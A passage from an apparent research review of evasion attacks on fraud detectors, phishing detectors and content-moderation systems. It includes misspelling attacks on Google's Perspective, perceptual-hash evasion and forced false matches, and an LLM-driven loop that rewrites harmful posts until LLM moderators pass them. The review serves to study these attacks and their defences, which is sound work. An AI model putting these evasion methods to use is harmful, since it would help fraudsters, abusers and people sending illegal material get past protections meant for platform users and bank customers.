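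2. A small neural network turns these into a probability distribution over the features the attacker controls. It sets an average for each feature and also how the features vary together, since high amounts might go with luxury shops, for example.
3. The attacker draws values from this distribution and submits the payment.
4. The reward is 1 if the rules and the model both accept the payment, and 0 otherwise.
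5. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky results don't change the network too much.

A wide distribution tries many kinds of payment, while a narrow one mostly repeats what has worked.

The researchers tested two detectors. One used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other used a neural network. Both had a rule that rejected any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The main tests used simulated customers, terminals and frauds, because public data on real payments hide what the features mean.

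For comparison, a "mimicry" attacker fitted a distribution to a sample of genuine payments and drew new payments from it, whereas FRAUD-RLA started with no data. In the table, the mimicry column gives the best result from several versions, and the FRAUD-RLA columns give the average success rate from the first attempt onwards.

| Detector | Attacker controls | Frauds missed before any attack | Mimicry | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 attempts | FRAUD-RLA, 4,000 attempts |
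|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all features | 18% | 86% | 15% | 75% |
| Random forest | raw features only | 18% | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | all features | 19% | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| Neural network | raw features only | 19% | 33% | 77% to 80% | 97% |

The rows for raw features are the realistic ones. The two models missed almost the same share of ordinary frauds, so a bank comparing them on past data would not have seen how differently they behave under attack. Against the forest, 4,000 attempts at learning gave a success rate only two percentage points higher than mimicry, and ten points higher than the share of frauds the forest missed anyway. Against the neural network, nearly four in five payments succeeded within the first 300 attempts.

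The forest resisted attacks less well on the real European payments. The features in this data are anonymous, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. When the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features, FRAUD-RLA's average success rate was 64% to 69% against the forest and 96% against the network. Forests look more robust than networks in these tests, but the 28% success rate against the forest may be peculiar to the simulator.

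The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each refusal uses up one card, 4,000 attempts use up about 2,880 cards against the simulated forest but only 120 against the network. An organised gang might be able to get 120 cards. However, the simulated detector answered at once and never changed, while a real bank could retrain its detector on the frauds it discovered. Lunghi and colleagues also left out categorical features and limits on how often someone can attempt payment, and they say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready to use against a real system.

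They balanced the data so that frauds and genuine payments were equally common, and argue that this doesn't directly affect the attack. They are right, because the attack never uses genuine payments, but the balancing does affect the detector. The forest's reported precision of 95% on balanced data implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments. Among a million payments with the real fraud rate of 0.17%, it would catch about 1,400 frauds and raise about 43,000 false alarms. A bank that couldn't handle that many false alarms would have to raise the cutoff for flagging a payment, and would then miss more fraud even without an attack.

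### Changing features that nobody can set

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, gave the attacker far more control. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, on the same European payments and attacked it with FGSM, using full knowledge of the model. With ε = 2.2, the share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded the logistic regression, 34 also evaded a random forest that had not been used to make them.

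Fok and colleagues report this as a transfer rate of 94%, but that rate excludes every fraud on which the attack had already failed. Only about 38% of the roughly 90 frauds that the logistic regression caught before the attack went on to fool the forest.

A more serious problem is that the attack changed values a fraudster can't set directly. To protect customers, the publishers of the data replaced all the features except time and amount with 28 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original features. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the attack moved every component by 2.2, taking one from −0.15 to −2.35. No one has shown that any real payment would produce the required values. The amount, which a fraudster can choose, changed only from 19.73 to 17.53.

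Their account of the attack's limits is also doubtful. The share of frauds caught stayed at 56% however far they raised ε above 2.2, which they interpret as a limit of FGSM. But with a linear score, a large enough FGSM step must push every fraud below the cutoff. More likely, the gradient was rounded to zero for the frauds with the highest scores, so the attack left them unchanged.

The forest's failure here is consistent with its resistance in Lunghi's simulation. When Lunghi and colleagues let their attacker control every feature of the European payments, FRAUD-RLA averaged 91% against a forest too. Which features the attacker controls seems to matter at least as much as which model the bank uses.

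### Which altered records are valid?

Payments and loan applications are tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on such data and looked for three kinds of constraint:

- Some features can't change, such as a date of birth. 33 studies respected this.
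- Each value must have a valid form, so an age can't be negative and a card can't be half Visa and half Mastercard. 38 studies respected this.
- Features must agree with one another, so total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. 28 studies respected this.

Only 13 studies respected all three. Just five of the 53 focused on finance, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one that measured success by how much money the bank lost.

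Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these constraints change the results. They attacked neural networks with a version of projected gradient descent that could move each feature by up to 0.1, where numerical features had a standard deviation of 1. In one test they let the attack ignore the constraints and discarded invalid records afterwards. In another they repaired the record after every step. For loans, the repair recalculated the monthly instalment:

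instalment = P · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. An attack that lowers only the recorded instalment to $300 describes a loan that can't exist.

A further test also held fixed the features that a real attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's answer, averaged over three runs.

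| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired at every step | Repaired, with some features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack made the loan model look almost perfectly safe, but only because an attack that ignores the constraints rarely produces valid records.

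Freezing features helped the attack on loans, even though it left fewer options. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to borrowers' control over features the loan model relies on, but that explains why the attack still worked, not why it produced more valid records. Their figures suggest that freezing helped by stopping the search from breaking rules that the repair didn't cover. About 2,830 records changed the model's answer in each test, but only 73% of them were valid without freezing.

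For online payments, the fall from 93.7 to 4.3 suggests that the model relies mainly on features a fraudster can't control. But the budget also ruled out some realistic attacks, such as trying a different type of card. The data have one column per card type, holding 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others. A change of 0.1 can turn (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1) at most, and the repair turns that back into (1, 0).

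Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with constraints. Zeng and colleagues scored how well each model ranked bad loans above good ones, on a measure where random ranking would score about 0.20. The ordinary model scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under attack, which is worse than random. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. With clipping of extreme values, the score under attack stayed at 0.105, which is unsurprising because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely makes a value extreme.

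### Measuring robustness in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replaced distance with the attacker's costs. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has no natural distance, but it does have a price. They define the attacker's profit from an altered record x′ as

profit = gain(x′) − cost(x, x′)

A disguise that costs $30 is worth using to steal $200 but not to steal $25. One attack searches for a disguise one change at a time, each time choosing the change that most raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer per dollar spent. It stops when the model's label changes.

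Another study used the same online payments as *FraudBench* but let the attacker change the card type, the email domain and the device. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded on 45% of the records it tried when the budget was $10, and on 57% when it was $30. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, it could succeed on nearly every record, with an average profit of $125, compared with about $10 for the least profitable model to attack. *FraudBench* found only a handful of successes. The difference comes at least partly from setting the budget in dollars rather than distance, because changing a card's type is a large move in distance but may cost only a few dollars.

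Kireev and colleagues probably overestimate the attacker's profits. Their attacker can test any number of records for free and see the model's score for each, whereas Lunghi's fraudster risks a card on every attempt and learns only whether the payment went through. The profits also depend on Kireev and colleagues' own estimates of what each change costs.

Defences can also take the attacker's costs into account. Kireev and colleagues adapted adversarial training by giving each record its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain minus the smallest profit that would make the attack worthwhile. If that profit is $50, the model is trained to withstand changes costing the attacker up to $150 on a $200 payment and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one. On a set of home-loan applications, training with the same budget for every record sometimes increased the attacker's profit, while training with individual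 budgets reduced it.

A bank could also ignore every feature a fraudster can change. For online payments, this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would score 50%, but made the model immune to all the changes considered. For a Twitter bot detector, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Kireev and colleagues therefore count a defence as useful only if it is more accurate than a model that ignores those features.

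### The cheapest parts of a phishing site to change

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords and card details, and their operators can change some features much faster than others. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) scores these changes by the time they take. The data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). Raising a surface feature, such as the site's security certificate, by one step scores 1 point, which represents up to a day's work. A step scores 3 points for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for the domain's age or traffic, which take weeks to build up.

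Researchers computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would make a model accept each phishing site it had caught. The four models were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, but the median cost of evading each was 2 units. More than 80% of the changes involved the same few features. For one model, these were where the page's links lead, its security certificate and where its forms send their data.

Allagan and colleagues tested whether the attack concentrated on surface features only because they had set a low penalty for changing them. On the same model, they quadrupled that penalty, making it equal to the penalty for changing a domain's age. The same three features still accounted for 82% of the changes, so the model evidently depended on them heavily.

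Removing features helped only when it took away the easy ways to evade detection. With eight features, most of them slow to change, and a rule that the slowest could never take a fully legitimate value, 17% to 19% of phishing sites could not get past the three tree-based models within the budget, but every site still got past a logistic regression. The tree-based models' accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 95% or more to about 90%.

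Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features, not the complexity of the model, determines robustness. They support this by proving that if one cheap change gets a given share of sites past a classifier, evasion for that share costs no more than that change. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't rule out a classifier that relies less on features that are cheap to change. They didn't try adversarial training, which helped in *FraudBench*.

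The experiments also altered records of features, not working web pages. A phisher can get a free certificate in a day, but it is harder to change where a form sends its data and still receive the stolen passwords. The data date from 2015 and omit newer signals, such as whether a page looks like a known brand's, so the exact figures may not apply to current detectors.

### Attacks tested on bank data

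Tekeste and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Michele Carminati and others that tested four detectors on payment records from one financial institution. Attackers with full knowledge of the system almost always succeeded against some of the four detectors. Without that knowledge, they succeeded 60% to 75% of the time. BankSealer, which learns without examples labelled as fraud, was harder to evade than a random forest or a neural network trained on labelled data.

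These rates are far above the 28% in Lunghi's simulation, but Lunghi and colleagues point out that Carminati's attackers could use malware to watch the victim's earlier payments. They could then choose frauds that fit the account's history, which someone with only a cloned card can't do. Lunghi and colleagues add that such attackers would also need control of the merchant's terminal if the bank used features based on the terminal's history.

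Tekeste and colleagues also cite work by Tommaso Paladini and others on two sets of real bank data, in which attackers took an average of €41,995 to €388,342 per victim over two months before the bank noticed. These attacks are poisoning rather than pure evasion, because frauds the bank misses enter its training data as genuine payments, and each retraining makes the model more likely to accept the next one.

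In both studies, researchers simulated fraud on recorded payments, so the results show what a well-informed fraudster could do, but not how often anyone does it. Zeng and colleagues cite worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024, but that total doesn't show how common evasion is either, because it includes payments that a model would have missed without any effort to deceive it.

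## Can content moderation be evaded?

Someone whose post fails a platform's checks can usually reword it and try again without losing anything, whereas a fraudster may lose a stolen card with every refused payment. But the intended readers still have to understand the reworded message, a constraint that most card fraud doesn't have.

### How a moderation pipeline works

Large platforms check posts in several stages, though the order and details vary:

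1. Hash matching compares each uploaded image with a list of known banned images.
2. Classifiers score new text and images for categories such as abuse or spam.
3. On some platforms, a language model judges the post against a written policy.
4. Human moderators review uncertain cases and posts that users report.
5. Users can appeal if they think the platform removed a post wrongly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most platforms to accept appeals and bars them from deciding appeals by software alone.

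Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator. Someone who lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.6 still has to get past the moderator. If they lower it to 0.4, nobody checks the post unless a user reports it.

An altered post can fool any of the automated stages. Human moderators are harder to fool, because a moderator who knows the slang can understand what the intended readers understand. But an attacker can overload the moderators with harmless posts that the software flags. Appeals correct only wrongful removals, since people whose rule-breaking posts stayed up have no reason to appeal.

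### Google's toxicity scorer

In February 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for its moderators in a first pass. Perspective will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

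*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested the API the month it launched, using nine insulting phrases from Perspective's own demonstration site. The researchers misspelled the insults or broke them up with dots and spaces, and the toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot", for example, lowered one score from 84% to 20%. An edit that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on that word in other phrases, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of edits.

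Perspective also mistook harmless phrases for toxic ones. When the researchers negated the original phrases, changing one to say "not an idiot", the toxicity scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Nine hand-edited phrases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that Perspective relied heavily on particular words.

A year later, in *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tried the same edits on the same phrases and got scores of 38% to 94%, so Google had evidently improved the model. Their own attack deleted all the spaces and added the word "love". This lowered every phrase's score to 37% or less, and Perspective described anything under 40% as unlikely to be toxic.

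One attack on hate-speech detectors deletes the spaces in a comment and adds the word "love". The original comment becomes one long unknown word, so "love" is the only word a word-based detector recognises. The attack reduced the F1 scores of five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less. (F1 combines the share of hateful posts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) Two detectors that read short runs of characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

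Adding "love" is a small good word attack. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that such attacks suit hate speech because adding ordinary sentences to a hateful post may not make it acceptable, even though adding a hateful sentence to an ordinary post makes it hateful. A classifier in which friendly words offset hateful ones does not account for this difference.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini's attack, which conflicts with Gröndahl's retest. The findings may differ because the 2026 paper concentrates on negation, while Gröndahl and colleagues retested misspellings. Google may have fixed the weakness involving misspellings but not the one involving negation.

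### Matching known images

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code that changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash should give similar codes to images that look alike, so that a platform can also recognise a resized or compressed copy. Apple announced a system of this kind, NeuralHash, in 2021. It would have checked photographs for known child sexual abuse material before they reached iCloud, but Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it computes a hash:

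1. A neural network turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, z.
2. The software multiplies z by a fixed table of numbers to get 96 values, yᵢ = bᵢ · z.
3. Each positive value becomes a 1 and each negative value a 0, which gives a 96-bit hash.

If one of the values is 0.01, a slight change to the image can push that value to −0.01 and flip the corresponding bit of the hash. The distance between two hashes is the number or share of bits that differ. A typical matching system flags an image if its hash is within a distance T of any hash on the list. Lowering T reduces false matches with unrelated pictures but misses more altered copies.

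Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and used its gradient to alter photographs so that they would no longer match. This changed the hash of all 10,000 test photographs, in about five steps on average. The most altered pixel moved by only about half a brightness level on average, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would probably undo many of the changes. One flipped bit also defeats only a system that requires identical hashes. But when the researchers let the attack run longer, it flipped more than half the bits in every photograph's hash, about the difference expected between two unrelated hashes, and the altered pictures still looked much like the originals. Ordinary photo editing requires no knowledge of the network, and some edits changed over 30% of the bits, though moderate compression changed only about 2%.

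*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested five other perceptual hashes, including Facebook's PDQ. The attacker could see the hash of any image but not how the software computed it. The attacker estimated the gradient from random changes to the image, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done with classifier scores. The attack succeeded on all 10,000 images for four of the hashes and on all but one for the fifth.

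They also explain why small changes are enough for hashes such as PDQ, which apply a linear transformation to a shrunken image. Before the software converts the result to bits, a change moves the hash by at most the change's L2 size, and by exactly that much if it is in the right direction. An attacker who knows the algorithm therefore needs a change no larger than T.

The platform could add altered copies to its list, but the attack can produce many different versions of each image. The platform could also raise the cutoff, but Jain and colleagues estimate that cutoffs high enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on encrypted messaging services.

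Both studies assume that the attacker can compute hashes freely, which is realistic when the software runs on the user's phone. Keeping it on a server gives only limited protection. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes work by Qingying Hao and others, who evaded server-side matching with a limited number of queries. It adds that a change that fools one perceptual hash is likely to fool many others.

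An attacker could also cause false matches, getting someone reported by sending them harmless-looking pictures. To test this, Struppek and colleagues made a stand-in list of banned hashes from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They took 10,000 other photographs, picked the nearest hash on the list for each, and altered the photograph until its hash was identical. They succeeded with 90.8% of the photographs. The changes were much larger than those needed for missed matches and sometimes left visible patches of colour. Choosing the nearest hash made the task easier, so an attacker who needed one particular hash might succeed less often.

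Apple's design limited the harm from a few false matches, because the company could decrypt a user's matched images only after the number of matches reached a threshold. An attacker could still send a user enough falsely matching pictures to reach that threshold, or send them to many users and overwhelm the reviewers.

Researchers have begun to use randomised smoothing to strengthen perceptual hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for deep perceptual hashes without retraining them. Its certificates cover small L2 changes to pixel values, but not transformations of the whole image. The paper leaves stronger adaptive attacks and forced false matches to future work.

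People who advertise illegal services don't need to make their changes to images invisible. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic advertising images that criminals had altered to get past explicit-content detectors. Class Central's summary of their conference talk puts the number of images at over 4,000. According to their slides, the images had visible noise, odd colours, distorted shapes or transparent boxes, unlike typical laboratory adversarial examples, but viewers could still see what was being sold. The total doesn't show what share of such advertising relied on altered images.

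### Rewriting posts until they pass

Language models now do some of the work that classifiers like Perspective used to do, but they are not always harder to fool. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared safety classifiers with language-model judges under the same attacks and found that which system held up best depended on the task.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model moderators against repeated attempts to evade them. The team, mostly from Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had passed a platform's moderation but were later reported by users. They selected posts with signs of deliberate disguise, such as sound-alike words, split characters or coded slang. The posts covered advertising that lures users to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded each post's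 intended meaning.

The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises. They attacked each cluster with one shared strategy, a written set of instructions for disguising posts. Each round ran as follows:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
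3. A comparison model rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
4. Another model reads these results and proposes a new strategy. The system keeps it only if the cluster's overall score improves.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp performed every step except moderation. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and scored at least 3 for preserving the harmful meaning, because a meaningless rewrite could pass any moderator. The table compares each moderator's misses on the original posts with the attack's success rate after twelve rounds.

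| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The figures in the first column are high partly because all these posts had already evaded one moderation system. Most of the attack's gains came in the early rounds. Abuse got past the leading models least often, at an average rate of 62.5%, and pornography most often, at 91.7%.

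The other six moderators were three small open models, each tested with and without extra safety training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The attack's average success rate against these six was 91.2%. The extra training lowered the rate from 92.2% to 89.1% on Qwen3-4B, but the rate rose from 91.2% to 91.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Jian and colleagues did not train any model on rewrites from their own attack, so these results provide little evidence about adversarial training.

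#### How well did the readability check work?

People reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and found that the harmful meaning survived in 81.3% of them. The share was 83.8% among rewrites that the comparison model had rated 3 or higher and 77% among those rated lower, so the rating barely predicted whether people could still see the harmful meaning.

Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound because the comparison model missed many rewrites that people found harmful. That claim is doubtful, because the model also accepted some rewrites that people did not find harmful. If the same proportions hold for the leading models, the true average success rate could be from about 67% to 82%, depending on how many low-rated rewrites got through.

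The comparison model saw the original post beside each rewrite, so its rating measures whether someone who knows the original can recognize it in the rewrite. That is easier than understanding the rewrite alone, which is what a customer scrolling past a disguised advertisement would have to do.

#### How much depends on the attacker?

Against the same moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack's success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% when Qwen3-32B replaced DeepSeek as the attacker, and to 12.3% when GPT-5.5 did. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so Qwen3-32B gained little and GPT-5.5 did worse than no attack. GPT-5.5 mostly refused, wrote harmless versions or returned warnings. Each replacement model also took over the comparison ratings, so part of each drop may come from differences in how strictly the models judged.

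The model that revised the attack's strategy could also read the moderator's reasons, whereas a real user may learn only that a post has disappeared. But some rewrites worked on moderators that had given no feedback. Rewrites made for GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini got past the other two 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 32% to 37% for the original posts.

Writers can disguise a Chinese word in many ways, using its sound or the parts of its characters, so the figures may not apply to other languages. The gap between the table's two columns still supports the case for adaptive testing.

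### Switching off part of a toxicity classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of toxicity classifiers that attacks exploit. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on the Jigsaw dataset of human-written comments and the ToxiGen dataset of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Each model has 144 attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a text. The researchers attacked the classifiers with word substitutions guided by gradients, then switched off one head at a time to see which change best corrected the resulting errors.

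On Jigsaw, after a single head was switched off, RoBERTa correctly classified about 70% of the texts that had fooled it, and BERT about 50%. On ToxiGen, switching off the best single head corrected about 24% of these errors for either model. The table compares accuracy on attacked texts after switching off two heads and after two kinds of retraining.

| Classifier and data | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked texts added to training data |
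|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

Accuracy before these repairs was close to zero only because the researchers had kept just the texts that fooled each classifier. The attack had failed on about two-thirds of the Jigsaw comments they tried against RoBERTa.

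The Jigsaw results are also less useful against evasion than they look. Only 7.9% of the attacked comments were toxic, so most successful attacks made a harmless comment look toxic. The head the researchers switched off helps detect toxicity, so without it the classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. On unaltered comments, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 37 points when 90% were.

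The repair worked better for some groups than for others. On ToxiGen, the share of errors it corrected ranged from about 10% for statements about Chinese people to 43% for statements about Native Americans. These gaps reflect differences in how well the repair worked, not in how often the attack succeeded, although Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret them as unequal vulnerability to attack. The samples were also small, with roughly 50 attacked ToxiGen texts per group for each model, and fewer than 30 for several groups in Jigsaw.

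### What stricter filters cost legitimate speakers

A platform can catch more disguised posts by lowering the score at which it removes them, but it will also remove more legitimate posts. Suppose 10,000 of a million daily posts break the rules. Suppose also that lowering the cutoff raises the share of these the platform catches from 80% to 90%, and the share of legitimate posts it removes from 0.5% to 2%. The platform would then catch 1,000 more rule-breaking posts a day and wrongly remove 14,850 more legitimate ones.

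EvoHarmBench doesn't count harmless posts that are wrongly blocked, so a moderator that blocked every post would get a perfect score. Jian and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of overall quality. They also told the moderators to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient, so some misses may reflect caution about silencing people.

Wrongful removals affect some speakers more than others. Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its Perspective score from 2% to 77%. Four of the five hate-speech models they tested also classified 60% to 77% of offensive but non-hateful tweets as hateful. The fifth misclassified only 11%, because over 40% of the words were outside its vocabulary and it treated unknown words as harmless.

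People can trigger a filter just by saying who they are. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most comments in Perspective's training data that mentioned terms for race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were mostly right, but the model learned to associate the terms with toxicity. A stricter cutoff would therefore tend to silence members of the groups targeted by abuse, who have more reason than most to use those terms.

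Some defences against evasion can block more harmless comments and users. Hosseini and colleagues suggested correcting the spelling of comments before scoring them, but warned that this might increase false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the check, which would punish people whose ordinary way of speaking the model wrongly flags. An appeal can restore a comment, but the discussion may be over by then.

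## Do real attackers use these methods?

Phishers, spammers and sellers of banned services try to get past classifiers, as the altered pornographic advertisements and disguised Chinese posts described earlier show. It is less clear whether they use gradients or surrogates. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly rely on simple tricks, which work and require fewer resources. The team included employees of Meta and of two security companies.

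### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held over 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But a keyword search is a poor measure of evasion, because a report about spam or card fraud may contain neither phrase, and a successful evasion may never become news.

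They then studied a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to look for company logos, login forms and similar features. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts the 9,174 it could not classify with confidence. Two of the researchers looked through these pages, stopping about halfway when they had found 100 possible deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers, some of which used more than one trick.

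| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how attackers made any particular page.

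Their sample may also have missed the best attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong adversarial example makes a model wrong with high confidence, so a phishing page successfully crafted with gradients would probably not be in the sample. We also can't tell from the sample how often the simple tricks succeed, because the detector sent all 100 pages to analysts, who could still catch them.

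### Skill, time and other layers of defence

In a 2021 competition, contestants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages' code without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team made 9,982, apparently with a largely automated attack.

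Research papers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, which would make the winners' method about 30 times more efficient. But the method depended on expert knowledge of web pages. The winners finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, though this overstates the work involved because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. A criminal who could query a detector freely might well prefer the automated attack.

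Large platforms restrict querying. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that a spammer has to get through on Facebook, which check in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour, and banned content. Only the last layer uses the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. The first blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on, and a spammer who is blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Fooling a single classifier in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could evade the whole system. However, the description doesn't show that Facebook is hard to evade, because it gives no figures for how much spam gets through.

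Much of the research has not involved whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

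Two of the five attacks were poisoning. In one, employees who feared that automation would replace them sabotaged the training labels. The other three were evasion. Two of these involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third was a fairly clear case, in which job applicants spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. Elsewhere in the survey, another respondent described users who tested comments on abuse and spam filters and told each other how to get past them.

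These answers suggest that recognised attacks are rare and involve trial and error. The answers can't show how many attacks succeed unnoticed. Also, only 5% of the sample came from finance, where the motive for evasion is especially strong.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) adds little on this question. It surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. Of the eight professionals who answered a question about attacks on neural networks, five chose poisoning and two chose altered inputs. The students completed a poisoning exercise and rated it as a way to learn, so the study doesn't compare professionals' views of evasion with researchers'.

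### How much access do outsiders have?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. The table compares the number of queries practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need. The remaining 19.1% of practitioners didn't answer.

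| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow it | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have too much access, because most of these attacks need a number of queries that few practitioners allow. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries works on every system that allows at least that many, or about 24% of the sample. An attack that needed fewer than 100 queries could work on between 29% and 44%.

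Practitioners may also underestimate how much access outsiders can get to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning had no protection for their models. An attacker who relies on transfer from a public model may not even need to query the target.

### Why limit the size of the change?

Most work on images gives the attacker a picture and allows only changes too small to notice. In their 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations with that restriction and found no convincing example. They also pointed out that an attacker could simply remove a stop sign rather than alter it.

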